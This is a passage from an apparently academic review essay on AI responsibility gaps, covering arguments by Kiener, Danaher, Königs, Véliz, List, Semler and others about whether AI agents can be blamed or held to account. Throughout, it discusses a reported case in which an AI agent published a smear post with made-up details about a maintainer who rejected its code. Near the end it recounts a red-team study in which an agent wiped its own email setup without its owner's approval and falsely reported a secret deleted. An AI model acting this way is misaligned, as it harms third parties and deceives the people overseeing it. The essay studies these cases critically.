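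When so many people could be held answerable, holding all of them answerable is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks it is not unjust to single out someone who volunteers to answer, because they have given others permission to do so.

### Whether an answer is enough

People who worry about gaps in blame may feel that Kiener has changed the subject. He replies that answerability is a genuine form of responsibility, so responsibility is not absent. He adds that even if answerability were not a genuine form of responsibility, people who had a fair and workable practice of answering to each other would not need any further kind. Such a practice could build trust and encourage care, and blame could still follow whenever the answers showed that someone was at fault.

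Answerability without fault fills some gaps. If a false cancer alarm calls only for an explanation and an apology, the people who built and approved the system can offer both. But Sparrow thinks the relatives of soldiers bombed while surrendering are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. Even if every engineer could explain their own work, there might be no one who could explain the attack. Kiener can accept this, because he says answering does not require a detailed report, but the relatives would still lack part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed. Shambaugh is in a similar position, since the operator cannot give him the reasons for the post.

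If a bombing seems to call for somebody to bear the guilt of a war crime, apologies from blameless engineers will not meet that need either. Kiener then has to rely on his second reply, that people can do without blame if they have a good enough practice of answering for harm. By his own account, that practice does not yet exist because nobody has solved the dilemma that abundance creates, so people may still need blame for now.

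Daniel Tigard has a different argument that there is no gap, which Danaher (2022) summarises in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine can't fittingly be held responsible either, the demand for a responsible party has no basis, so there is still no gap. Tigard is also a pluralist about responsibility. According to Oimann and Tollon in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he holds that responsibility involves more than openness to blame, and that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

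Tigard's dilemma omits cases where a human bears some responsibility but too little. He also assumes that people cannot legitimately demand a responsible party when none exists, which believers in gaps deny. His pluralism about responsibility does not settle whether gaps exist, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also recognise several kinds of responsibility and conclude that there are at least four gaps. For example, a programmer who answers a victim's questions meets one demand, but the victim may have others.

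### An old problem

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because it repeats an older one. Before P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person determine whether others may hold them responsible. Many read Strawson as arguing the reverse, that practices of holding people responsible, and feelings such as resentment, determine who is responsible.

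Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers by which of these views they seem to assume. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who both believe that autonomous weapons leave gaps, start from capacities such as control. So do Himmelreich and others whom Oimann and Tollon classify as doubting that gaps exist. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from practices and see no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in gaps. This makes sense, because someone who thinks that practices determine responsibility can expect the practices to adapt.

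Starting from practices also has a problem, which is that toddlers would not become blameworthy just because people began to blame them. Defenders usually reply that a reaction counts only if it is fitting, but then they have to explain what makes it fitting. This matters for AI because psychological studies have found that people are willing to blame robots. Someone who starts from practices needs a reason not to conclude that robots are responsible, while someone who starts from capacities has to explain why people are mistaken to blame them.

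This explains why some of these writers fail to address each other's arguments, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. Himmelreich and Sparrow, for example, both start from capacities but disagree about whether a commander who controls only the risk of a harm has enough control to be responsible for it. Oimann and Tollon also place Danaher among the doubters based on a 2016 paper about punishment, although his 2022 paper accepts that machines create gaps.

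In *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda (2024) also thinks the problem is old, but traces it to organisations. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, people can treat it as they would a responsible company. If it is not, the gap is just the problem of many hands. AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as vast databases and the criteria that developers use in training. AI systems are also becoming more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

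Many real cases fit this account, but it is not clear that all do. Suppose one careful engineer designs, builds and runs a machine alone, and it injures someone in a way she could not have foreseen. Only one person is involved, yet nobody may be to blame. Llorca Albareda could call this an accident, but then Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's no-blame argument removes the gap, not the comparison with many hands.

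### Handing over tragic choices

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap because it relieves them of tragic choices. A tragic choice is a conflict between moral obligations or values in which the chooser has to sacrifice one for another. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and time to save only one. Some philosophers think the conflict is only apparent, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible or because saving more years of healthy life settles the matter. Danaher follows Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams in thinking that the duty to the other patient keeps some moral force after the choice is made. Williams compared moral conflicts to conflicts of desire. Someone who gives up a fellowship in New York for a holiday in Aruba may still regret missing the fellowship, whereas a false belief about a date disappears when they check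 the calendar.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can pretend there is no conflict, but this is dishonest and the pretence may collapse. They can take responsibility for the choice, but this may bring guilt and unfair punishment. Or they can delegate it, which often just moves the burden to someone else. Social media companies, for instance, pay moderators to look at traumatic material so other people don't have to.

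Danaher thinks people should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. A machine does not suffer from making a tragic choice, so delegating the choice to one can remove the burden without passing it to anybody else, but only if people do not then trace responsibility back to a human. He restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

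Danaher considers four objections, one of which is that a lottery would work just as well, as when sailors on a sinking raft draw lots. He accepts this where the claims are equal. But dividing money between hospitals involves many unequal considerations, and a system that weighs them may be better than chance.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that people do not lose any responsibility by delegating. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher compares the managers to two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. The farmers are responsible for going to the arbitrator, but not for where the arbitrator draws the line. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice, even when a human makes it.

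The comparison with the arbitrator is weaker than it looks, because an arbitrator is a person who can defend the decision. The point about unfairness also counts against Danaher's own thesis. If nobody should be responsible for a tragic choice, then no responsibility is missing when a machine makes it. What he welcomes is therefore not a gap under the definitions that require responsibility or blame to be fitting.

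A further objection is that people will use machines to hide their own responsibility. Danaher discusses Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its advertising system when it emerged that the system had facilitated antisemitic adverts. He replies that people should openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and that social insurance could compensate anyone who suffers unexpected harm. These measures help only if someone answers for the judgement that the choice was tragic.

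The last objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that some US states used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The debate that followed showed that a system cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, so its designers have to choose between them explicitly. Danaher concedes that some systems expose such trade-offs, but replies that designers can make a system opaque and sometimes should do so for tragic choices.

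That reply shows that Danaher's argument leaves out the patient who is refused treatment and wants to know why. Opacity may spare the person who would otherwise have to choose, but it is a loss to that patient. Nor is opacity needed to relieve guilt, since a doctor can be blameless and still explain why another patient came first. Danaher's argument gives some reason to tolerate a gap in blame, but much less reason to tolerate a gap in answerability.

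### Whether a gap need worry anyone

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about such gaps to say when they occur and why they matter, though he does not deny that they could occur. For Königs, there is a gap when a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though the vehicle acted on its own. So gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs asks what behaviour would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one.

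This is a hard question for anyone who thinks that autonomy removes responsibility completely. But Königs sets aside cases where autonomy only reduces responsibility, and these may be the most common. Rathbun's autonomy, for example, does not fully excuse the operator, but it may reduce the operator's blame, and on the mismatch view that is enough for a gap.

One worry about responsibility gaps is that people will take less care if nobody is responsible for what their machines do. Königs replies that careless people remain blameworthy, so they still have a reason to be careful. This answers much of the worry, if others can find out who was careless. Königs also rejects Sparrow's view that gaps make autonomous weapons incompatible with fighting justly.

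Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues that it is inconsistent to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. Being bad is part of what "calamity" means, but not part of what "hurricane" means, since a hurricane far out at sea can trouble nobody. Champagne thinks being bad is also part of what "responsibility gap" means. Being able to hold someone responsible is good because it discourages harm, so being unable to do so is bad.

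Königs anticipated this charge. His definition requires only that responsibility be absent because of the machine's autonomy, not that it be appropriate, so it is closer to the hurricane than to the calamity. He accepts that others may define gaps as problematic, but says he would then deny that any exist. Champagne regards an outright denial as more consistent and would count it as progress. Their remaining disagreement is largely about the word "gap", and defining it does not settle whether anything bad happens when a careful person's machine does harm.

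Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit harm. Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine, because its makers have no say in what it decides. This seems too strong, since Champagne accepts that such machines have tendencies and that people can refuse to release them. If someone releases a machine knowing that it may do serious harm, others can blame them for that choice.

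Huzeyfe Demirtas goes further than Königs, as the title of his 2025 article shows: *AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic*. In a 2023 dissertation that Champagne quotes, Demirtas imagines a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions and shoots an arrow into a war zone, where it kills someone. Demirtas thinks the soldier is not responsible for the death. He thinks the same is true if a drone mistakes a civilian for a threat despite every precaution, and that this is no reason to avoid developing or using AI.

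Champagne replies that an arrow can only go astray, whereas an AI system can do something terrible while working as designed. Champagne instead compares such a system to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to go. If police officers carried such guns, people would ask why anyone had issued them. The reply fits Sparrow's example of an aircraft that understands that soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway. It fits less well when a drone misidentifies a civilian, because that error is much closer to an arrow going astray.

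A responsibility gap that existed before AI may still be harmful. The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* involved no AI, but people were still troubled that nobody received a penalty that seemed heavy enough. If AI systems make such cases more common, people could regularly face in hospitals and public offices the kind of shortfall in punishment that they put up with after a rare disaster.

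## Whether an AI agent can be morally responsible

Pettit thinks a company can be to blame in its own right, so after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, people could blame the ferry company for what they couldn't blame on individuals. If an AI agent could also be to blame in its own right, people could close some of the gaps that machines leave by blaming the agent. Few philosophers think any AI agent qualifies today. Some of the reasons against it would rule out every possible machine, while others concern only current systems and may stop applying as those systems change.

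### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the bar for moral agency unusually low. They count something as an agent if it has three features:

- **Interactivity.** It responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which its state changes.

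Whether a system has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the aspects of the system an observer chooses to describe. Someone who watched only MJ Rathbun's public activity would probably find all three. The agent reacted when Scott Shambaugh closed its request, kept working, apparently without prompting, and could rewrite its own personality file. An engineer who looked at the underlying language model might not find adaptability, because a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while it is in use. To the engineer, an edited file is new input to an unchanged program. Floridi and Sanders can accept both descriptions because each uses a different level of abstraction.

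Floridi and Sanders add a threshold to their account of agents to define moral agents. The observer decides what to measure, and an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For example, a hospital might set a maximum dose for software that dispenses drugs. The software can count as good or evil in this sense without free will, feelings or mental states. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" and also apply it to animals and organisations.

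They can be this generous because they separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They call an agent accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states (quoted in Véliz 2021, *Moral zombies*). "Accountable" here means something close to causally responsible, not answerable to a forum. Rathbun would be accountable for the smear in this sense. People could call its conduct bad and correct the agent or switch it off, but they would have no grounds to blame it.

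Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as a fitting target of praise or blame. The dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. Engineers may find it useful to grade software as good or bad without asking about its mind. But a moral agent that cannot deserve blame cannot fill a responsibility gap, so anyone who wants machines to fill these gaps must show that machines can deserve blame.

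### Companies and machines

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, approaches the question of whether an AI agent can be morally responsible by starting from companies, states and other organised groups, which many people already hold responsible.

List first argues that such groups really are agents. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations explain states' behaviour in a similar way. If social scientists cannot explain a group's behaviour without ascribing goals and beliefs to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has them. A firm counts as an agent by this test, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not. List defines an agent as something that has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. He thinks brains, computers and organisations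 can all meet this definition, and he describes companies as AI systems that run on social hardware.

Responsibility requires more than agency, since animals are agents too. List adds three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and jointly sufficient. They closely match the usual conditions for blame. The agent needs control over its choice and at least reasonable access to the relevant information. It must also be a moral agent, which for List means it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.

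A well-run company can meet these conditions. Its ethics committee and compliance department judge what it may do, and its procedures put those judgements into effect. Outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons in reply, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". None of the conditions requires a biological body or feelings, so if a company can meet them, List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not.

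List holds that an AI system's operators, owners and designers are responsible for the parts they play, but their shares may not add up to the responsibility that the harm seems to warrant. Like Sparrow, he compares a system's makers to the parents of grown-up children. He does not argue that machines must be responsible because somebody has to be. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which no human is to blame, and the hurricane is not responsible either.

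A referee pointed out to List a weakness in the comparison with companies. A company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, and a machine has no members. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. This leaves open the possibility that a machine could respond to moral reasons, but it also makes companies weaker evidence for it, because the non-human agents that best fit the conditions all have human members.

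Someone who finds the idea of responsible machines absurd could instead take List's parallel between groups and machines as a reason to stop blaming companies and to blame only the people who run them. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, argue that neither robots nor groups are morally responsible.

### A current agent under List's conditions

In 2021, List still saw a big gap between systems that pursue goals and systems that are moral agents. AI agents have changed a lot since then, and Rathbun is a reasonable test case, assuming it acted alone.

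The agent had a fair amount of control over its actions. It had its own accounts, nobody had to approve its posts, and it could have complained politely or moved on to another project. Its personality file did include an instruction not to stand down. If the operator wrote that line, the agent was a little like a person brought up on propaganda, and List thinks brainwashing reduces responsibility. But the instruction left many options open, and people also act on traits they did not choose.

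On knowledge, the agent had Shambaugh's public record in front of it and could have checked the details it made up. A person who publishes made-up details without checking them cannot plead ignorance. Responsibility may also require some self-knowledge, since an agent can hardly guard against tendencies it doesn't know it has. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews the experiments on this. Language models have some ability to predict their own behaviour, and can describe habits that researchers have trained into them. The researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. He found a limited and highly unreliable form of introspection.

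Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite psychological evidence that people, too, often do not know why they acted and make up reasons when asked. Some of the cited experiments are disputed, such as those in which national flags changed how people voted. But if even part of this evidence holds, poor self-knowledge does not distinguish machines from people.

The main doubt is whether Rathbun meets the condition of moral agency. It produced many moral arguments and later an apology, which would be enough if making moral judgements only meant producing such sentences. But List also requires an agent to respond to its judgements, and Rathbun's record on this is poor. It used its moral arguments to attack someone, and its list of lessons for next time included the observation that research is "weaponizable". We would doubt a person's public apology if they had written the same thing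 in a diary.

Neither one bad episode nor good behaviour can settle whether any current system responds to moral reasons. List describes two ways to build a moral machine. Programmers can write moral rules into it, which makes its conduct easier to check in advance but requires them to codify morality. Or they can train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. Developers of language models rely heavily on training, so when an agent behaves well, an observer cannot easily tell whether it is following moral reasons or a pattern that usually coincides with them.

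### Doubts about today's systems

Several recent authors argue that current AI systems fall short in more basic ways. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that these systems have genuine agency, let alone moral agency, because they operate within the rigid bounds of pre-programmed objectives and cannot reflect critically on themselves. The claim about objectives does not fit Rathbun very well, since its operator claims to have asked for bug fixes and got a character attack. The claim about reflection fits better, since an agent that can edit its own instructions may change what it pursues without considering whether the change is good.

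In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) concludes that language models and systems that learn by trial and reward have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. Semler thinks this is true on both main views about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. On one view, a system has them if it contains the right sort of inner representations. On the other, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has them if people can usefully predict and explain its behaviour by assuming that it does.

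Dennett's test is the harder one for sceptics to apply to an agent like Rathbun. The obvious explanation of the attack is that the agent wanted Matplotlib to accept its code and believed that Shambaugh stood in the way. A sceptic can instead say that the model had learned from human writing how a rejected contributor might lash out, and produced more of the same. If that is right, a small change in the wording of its instructions might have made it gracious, and the supposed desire would explain very little. Researchers can investigate which explanation predicts better, and the answer may differ between systems.

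In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models trained on human feedback cannot be governed by norms because of how they work. On Sarma's account, a system governed by norms must treat some limits as absolute and stop before crossing one, even if continuing would bring a better result. Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. When the instruments contradict each other, the autopilot keeps calculating from bad data, whereas the pilot sees that it is wrong to continue. Training on human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, from which Sarma concludes that the finished system can only trade these values off against each other.

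That conclusion does not follow from how a system was trained. When a trained model writes a sentence, it acts on the dispositions training gave it, without reference to the score, and those dispositions could include refusing certain things whatever the apparent benefit. Natural selection also works, in effect, on a single measure, reproductive success, yet it produced people who rule out some acts entirely. Sarma may still be right that no current model has firm limits, but researchers would have to show this by studying the models.

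Fenoglio holds instead that no amount of study could settle the matter, because responsibility is a position within a human practice of asking for reasons, challenging them and imposing consequences. A model's words enter the practice when people take them up, but the model itself commits to nothing, and greater capability would not change this. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

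Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, similarly argue that agency is something people ascribe to each other in particular settings, not a property that models have to varying degrees. They point out that a company that persuades the public its product is an agent may find it easier to shift blame onto it.

This is a good reason to distrust sales talk about agents. As an argument that machines can't be responsible, it has the same problem as other views that start from practices, because anyone who thinks it would be a mistake to hold a chatbot responsible must still explain what the chatbot lacks.

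### Whether responsibility requires feeling

Véliz has an answer, which is that it feels nothing. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether there could be moral zombies, which would give to charity, keep promises and betray their friends just as people do, but without any pleasure, pain, guilt or sympathy. She thinks they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are in the same position. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

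1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone.
2. To act for such a reason, a being must understand what it is to be hurt, and must care.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand and care in this way.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose someone asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moves for that reason, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping is following an instruction, since it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. A being doesn't need to have felt a particular kind of pain to sympathise with someone who feels it. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like.

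Some of Véliz's supporting examples are dated. In 2021 she wrote that people can program an algorithm but not reason with it, and that a chess program with moral objections to its work could at least shut itself off in protest. Language models now refuse some requests and often change course when a user argues with them. But her main argument does not depend on these examples. On her account, a moral zombie would behave exactly as people do, so no improvement in behaviour could turn an algorithm into a moral agent.

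The argument depends most on its third premise, which critics can challenge in two ways. The premise is most plausible for wrongs that consist in causing pain. It is less clear that someone must have felt pain to understand why a clerk should not forge a signature or count one side's votes twice. Véliz can reply that an agent that has never felt pain might understand the rule but would not care about it, because she follows David Hume in thinking that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. Philosophers who think that judging an act to be right can itself move a person to do it will reject this reply, continuing a dispute with Hume's followers that began long before AI.

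The other objection is to the assumption that caring has to involve feeling. In a thesis that Véliz supervised, Semler argues that a moral agent does not need consciousness. Semler takes a functionalist view, on which moral agency depends on what a being can do, not what it is made of. The thesis opens with TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and deals with people but whose insides are unknown. Semler asks whether TJ's standing would change if scientists found that TJ's brain consisted of gummy worms. Someone who says no accepts that the material is irrelevant but can still hold that experience matters, because a brain made of gummy worms might feel something.

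Psychopaths can discuss morality and are often intelligent, but they show little guilt or sympathy. If they are responsible for what they do, responsibility does not require moral emotion. Véliz, following the philosopher Neil Levy, replies that they are not full moral agents because they know what other people consider wrong but have no convictions of their own. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which suggests that reduced feeling may be part of the reason. She also argues that psychopaths do feel something, so they are not a counterexample to her claim that some feeling is necessary.

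A nurse whose emotions have gone flat through depression is a harder case for Véliz. The nurse feels no sympathy for her patients, but she looks after them properly because she thinks she owes it to them. If she began to skip their medication, people would blame her. Véliz can answer that the nurse remembers what suffering is like. Only a person who had never felt anything at all would settle the question, and there is no such person. Human cases can therefore show that people remain responsible after a great loss of feeling, but not that someone who had never had feelings would be responsible.

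The fourth premise is factual. Véliz admits that she cannot prove algorithms have no feelings, but says she cannot prove it of rocks either, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks algorithms do. Barrow (2022), summarizing Véliz's article in *Moral Zombies*, replies that rocks do not affect the world as algorithms do. If responsibility depends on something nobody can check from outside, people may misjudge it when the stakes are high. This shows that Véliz's criterion is hard to use, but it could still be correct. Véliz allows that robots might one day have desires and values, but this would be because they had become sentient, which might require a body, and not because they had become more intelligent.

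Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape blame and grow careless. The worry is reasonable, but it does not bear on whether an algorithm is a moral agent. List warns against calling a hurricane responsible just because that would be convenient, and it would be just as mistaken to deny that a machine is responsible because accepting it would be inconvenient. Blaming a machine also need not reduce anyone else's blame if, as Zimmerman holds, responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided.

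### Having something to lose

Since Matthias, philosophers have mostly traced responsibility gaps to a lack of knowledge or control. Vallor and Vierkant think these are the wrong conditions to focus on, because human beings often lack both and still hold each other responsible.

On a view drawn from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, blame and praise help to make people responsible agents, rather than coming only after they have become responsible. A man who sees that his joke has hurt a colleague, and who is bothered by her anger, becomes a little more sensitive to hurting people. Holding him responsible is justified because it tends to produce better agents, even if he did not fully understand or control what he said.

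This works only between people who can affect each other. The man minds because he can feel shame and could lose her friendship. Vallor and Vierkant argue that AI systems lack this vulnerability because they do not have the moral and emotional experiences through which blame could affect them. They think the larger problem is that the people who build and run these systems are often out of reach too, because large organisations divide the work among so many people that hardly anyone has to face the person harmed. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, the outline of a doctoral project that the two supervise, warns that people may lose sight of the human origins of the harm technology does to them.

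The Matplotlib case fits this description closely. Shambaugh appeared under his own name and had a reputation to lose. The agent, as far as anyone can tell, had no reputation that mattered to it, and its operator stayed anonymous. The agent's log of lessons also supports Vallor and Vierkant's argument. A person who learns from blame usually learns because it hurts, which steers them away from what they did. Without anything like that, feedback could teach an agent almost anything, including how to attack people more effectively.

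Their argument faces two difficulties. One is that people can be to blame even when blame cannot affect them. A dictator whom nobody dares to criticise, and who would not care if they did, is still to blame for his crimes. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that blame can normally affect beings of his kind, and that he learned to tell right from wrong by being open to it. This reply is plausible, but it implies that machines lack a certain history or nature, not just present exposure to other people's anger.

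The other difficulty is that "vulnerability" may mean two things. If it means that a being can suffer, the argument depends on sentience, like Véliz's, and raises the same disputes. If it means only that others can set back a being's aims, a machine could be vulnerable. An engineer could give an agent a budget, a public record and a long-term goal, and arrange for it to lose all three if it misbehaves. Companies are vulnerable in roughly this way. Véliz would say that an agent can't lose anything if it doesn't value anything, and that talk of machine "drives" is only figurative. But fines change what companies do even though companies don't feel anything when they pay them.

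### Punishing a machine

Sparrow argued that machines cannot be responsible because only a being that can suffer can be punished. Véliz agrees, calling the imprisonment of a robot "mere staging" because confinement is a punishment only for someone who values freedom. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* extends the point to praise and blame, which make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Lauwaert and Oimann also think there is no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it. They add that practices change, and that people once found the idea of women's rights ridiculous. But women already had everything that rights require, whereas most sceptics think machines lack something that responsibility requires.

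How pointless it would be to blame a machine depends on what blame is for. Gogoshin (2024) sorts philosophers' answers in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*. Some see blame as a deterrent. A threatened penalty could in principle influence a machine that took future consequences into account, but retraining the machine or switching it off would usually be simpler. Others see blame as a message that calls for a reply. On Miranda Fricker's version, the aim is remorse, which she describes as a pained perception of the wrong one has done, so a machine without feelings could not give the right reply. Still others see blame as a protest. A victim who protests rejects the idea that their treatment was acceptable, and may be seeking recognition from the wider community as much as from the wrongdoer. Shambaugh's public account of the attack could serve this purpose regardless of how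 the agent interpreted it.

So blaming a machine would serve some purposes but not others. Gogoshin assumes that machines cannot deserve blame, does not conclude that they can be responsible, and questions how much good blame does even among humans. Whether punishing someone is useful is a separate question from whether they are responsible. For example, a murderer who dies before the trial can no longer be punished but is still responsible for the murder.

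Defenders of corporate responsibility have also faced the claim that a responsible being must be able to feel guilt, which is harder to answer. In "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that even if moral agency requires guilt, some companies are capable of it, and that this guilt belongs to the company and not just to its staff. Their account focuses on the function of guilt. A guilty agent regards itself as having done wrong, and this disposes it to apologise, make amends and act differently. Suppose a chemical firm finds that it has poisoned a river. It admits fault, pays for the clean-up and changes its procedures, and ten years later new managers still treat the damage as something the firm must make up for. The firm has a lasting state that does most of what guilt does in a person, even though the firm has no conscious experience.

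This account would not exclude a machine. An AI agent would need a state that arose because it judged that it had done wrong, lasted from one task to the next, and changed its conduct even when this put it at a disadvantage and nobody was watching. An apology is weak evidence of such a state. Language models are trained on many human apologies, and Fenoglio quotes Lindsey's remark that models have a playbook for acting like introspective agents whether or not they are. Rathbun's apology may have been only imitation of this kind. It would be better evidence if an agent found and corrected the copies of a false post without being told to.

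A critic of Björnsson and Hess can say that a firm's guilt is real only because people inside it feel bad about what it did, in which case the account does not apply to machines. If the firm's guilt does not depend on anyone's feelings, the critic still has to explain why a machine in a similar state would only be imitating guilt. People who accept corporate guilt will find machine guilt hard to rule out in principle, though anyone who thinks guilt must be painful will reject both.

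No machine yet meets all these conditions, and List does not suggest waiting for one. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or people who legally represent them, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, argues that requiring a moral machine asks too much, because one is so hard to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

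### Wrongdoing without responsibility

Most of these arguments assume that a being is either a full moral agent or just a cause of good and bad events, like the weather. Semler thinks there is something in between. A deontic moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally wrong, and a responsible moral agent is one that others can also hold responsible for those actions. A five-year-old who bites his sister because she has his toy does something wrong, not just unfortunate, but few people would hold him responsible as they would an adult.

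The boy is exempt from responsibility, but he understands enough for his action to count as wrong. Floridi and Sanders also separate morality from responsibility, but they count far more things as moral agents. Under their threshold, even a drug dispenser could count as evil, whereas Semler requires an agent to be capable of intentional action.

If AI agents could act wrongly without being responsible, some responsibility gaps would be easier to understand. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that when a machine does harm, either somebody is to blame or it was an accident. Semler's distinction allows a third possibility, a wrong for which nobody is responsible. That would explain why a smear seems different from a crash caused by the sun, even if every human involved took care. The victim of a smear could rightly say that he was wronged, and ask others to acknowledge this, even if nobody was to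 blame.

Semler does not think that current AI agents are moral agents. If they have no mental states, they do not act intentionally, and Semler also finds that they lack the moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons that moral agency requires. On that view, the agent did no wrong when it attacked Shambaugh, and any wrong was the operator's. Semler holds that a machine could still become a moral agent, and even a responsible one, without being conscious. Such a machine would differ from people in ways that matter, and its lack of consciousness would keep it from some roles in the moral community.

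A machine that could do wrong but not answer for it would also change what its operator owes to others. When a five-year-old bites another child, his parents usually apologise to the other family and try to teach him not to do it again. They do this even if they could not have prevented the bite, because the child is theirs to bring up and he has wronged someone. An operator whose agent had wronged someone would have a similar reason to apologise, correct the record and change the agent, even if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

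## Whether an AI agent can be held to account

A minister who took office yesterday has to answer to parliament for a failure that happened last year. Nobody blames her for it, but members of parliament can question her, judge what her department did and press her to put it right. Someone can be accountable without being at fault, so institutions might still hold an AI agent to account even if no AI agent is a moral agent. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the agent would have to explain its conduct to a forum that could question it, judge it and impose consequences.

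### Agents designed to answer

Most research on accountable AI is about how people can keep track of what a system does. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what a software agent would need in order to take part in accountability relations itself, both by giving accounts and by demanding them. They adopt the three phases described by Thomas Schillemans, a scholar of public administration, which are an account, a debate and a judgement that may lead to a sanction or another remedy.

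They illustrate this with a fictional rescue effort after an earthquake. A robot carrying medical supplies makes way for a robot rescuing casualties, takes a longer route and meets a hazard not on its map. It arrives hours late, and wounded people get worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot replies that its rules allow a request only if the current map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

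The process in this story does some good even though nobody punishes the robot. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: correcting the failure, compensating the victim, sanctioning whoever was responsible and preventing a repeat. Only sanctioning seems to require an actor that cares what happens to it. A forum that mainly wants to put things right and learn from failures could get much of what it wants from a robot like this.

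The robot's explanation is useful because it identifies the rule the robot actually followed. Designers can ensure this in a system that looks up its rules, but it is harder with a language model, which generates an explanation much as it generates any other text. Cranefield and Oren want agents to record the situation at each decision, the options they considered and their justification for choosing one. How much to record and how to condense it for a human are open problems. Such a record can show what an agent did, but it is less reliable about why, because the model may have written the justification itself.

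### What agents told their owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that ran on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to a chat server and control of its own virtual computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With her approval, but without asking its owner, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. On another occasion, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it replied to the next person who wrote to it.

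A false account does not rule out accountability. Auditors exist because bookkeepers sometimes make mistakes or lie. Ash's owner caught the error because he could check the mailbox himself, and any forum that questions an agent needs similar access to the facts. Without that access, a fluent account can persuade people. Nguyen and colleagues note Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took Rathbun's side. Those comments came mainly from discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog, not to Shambaugh's account or the original request.

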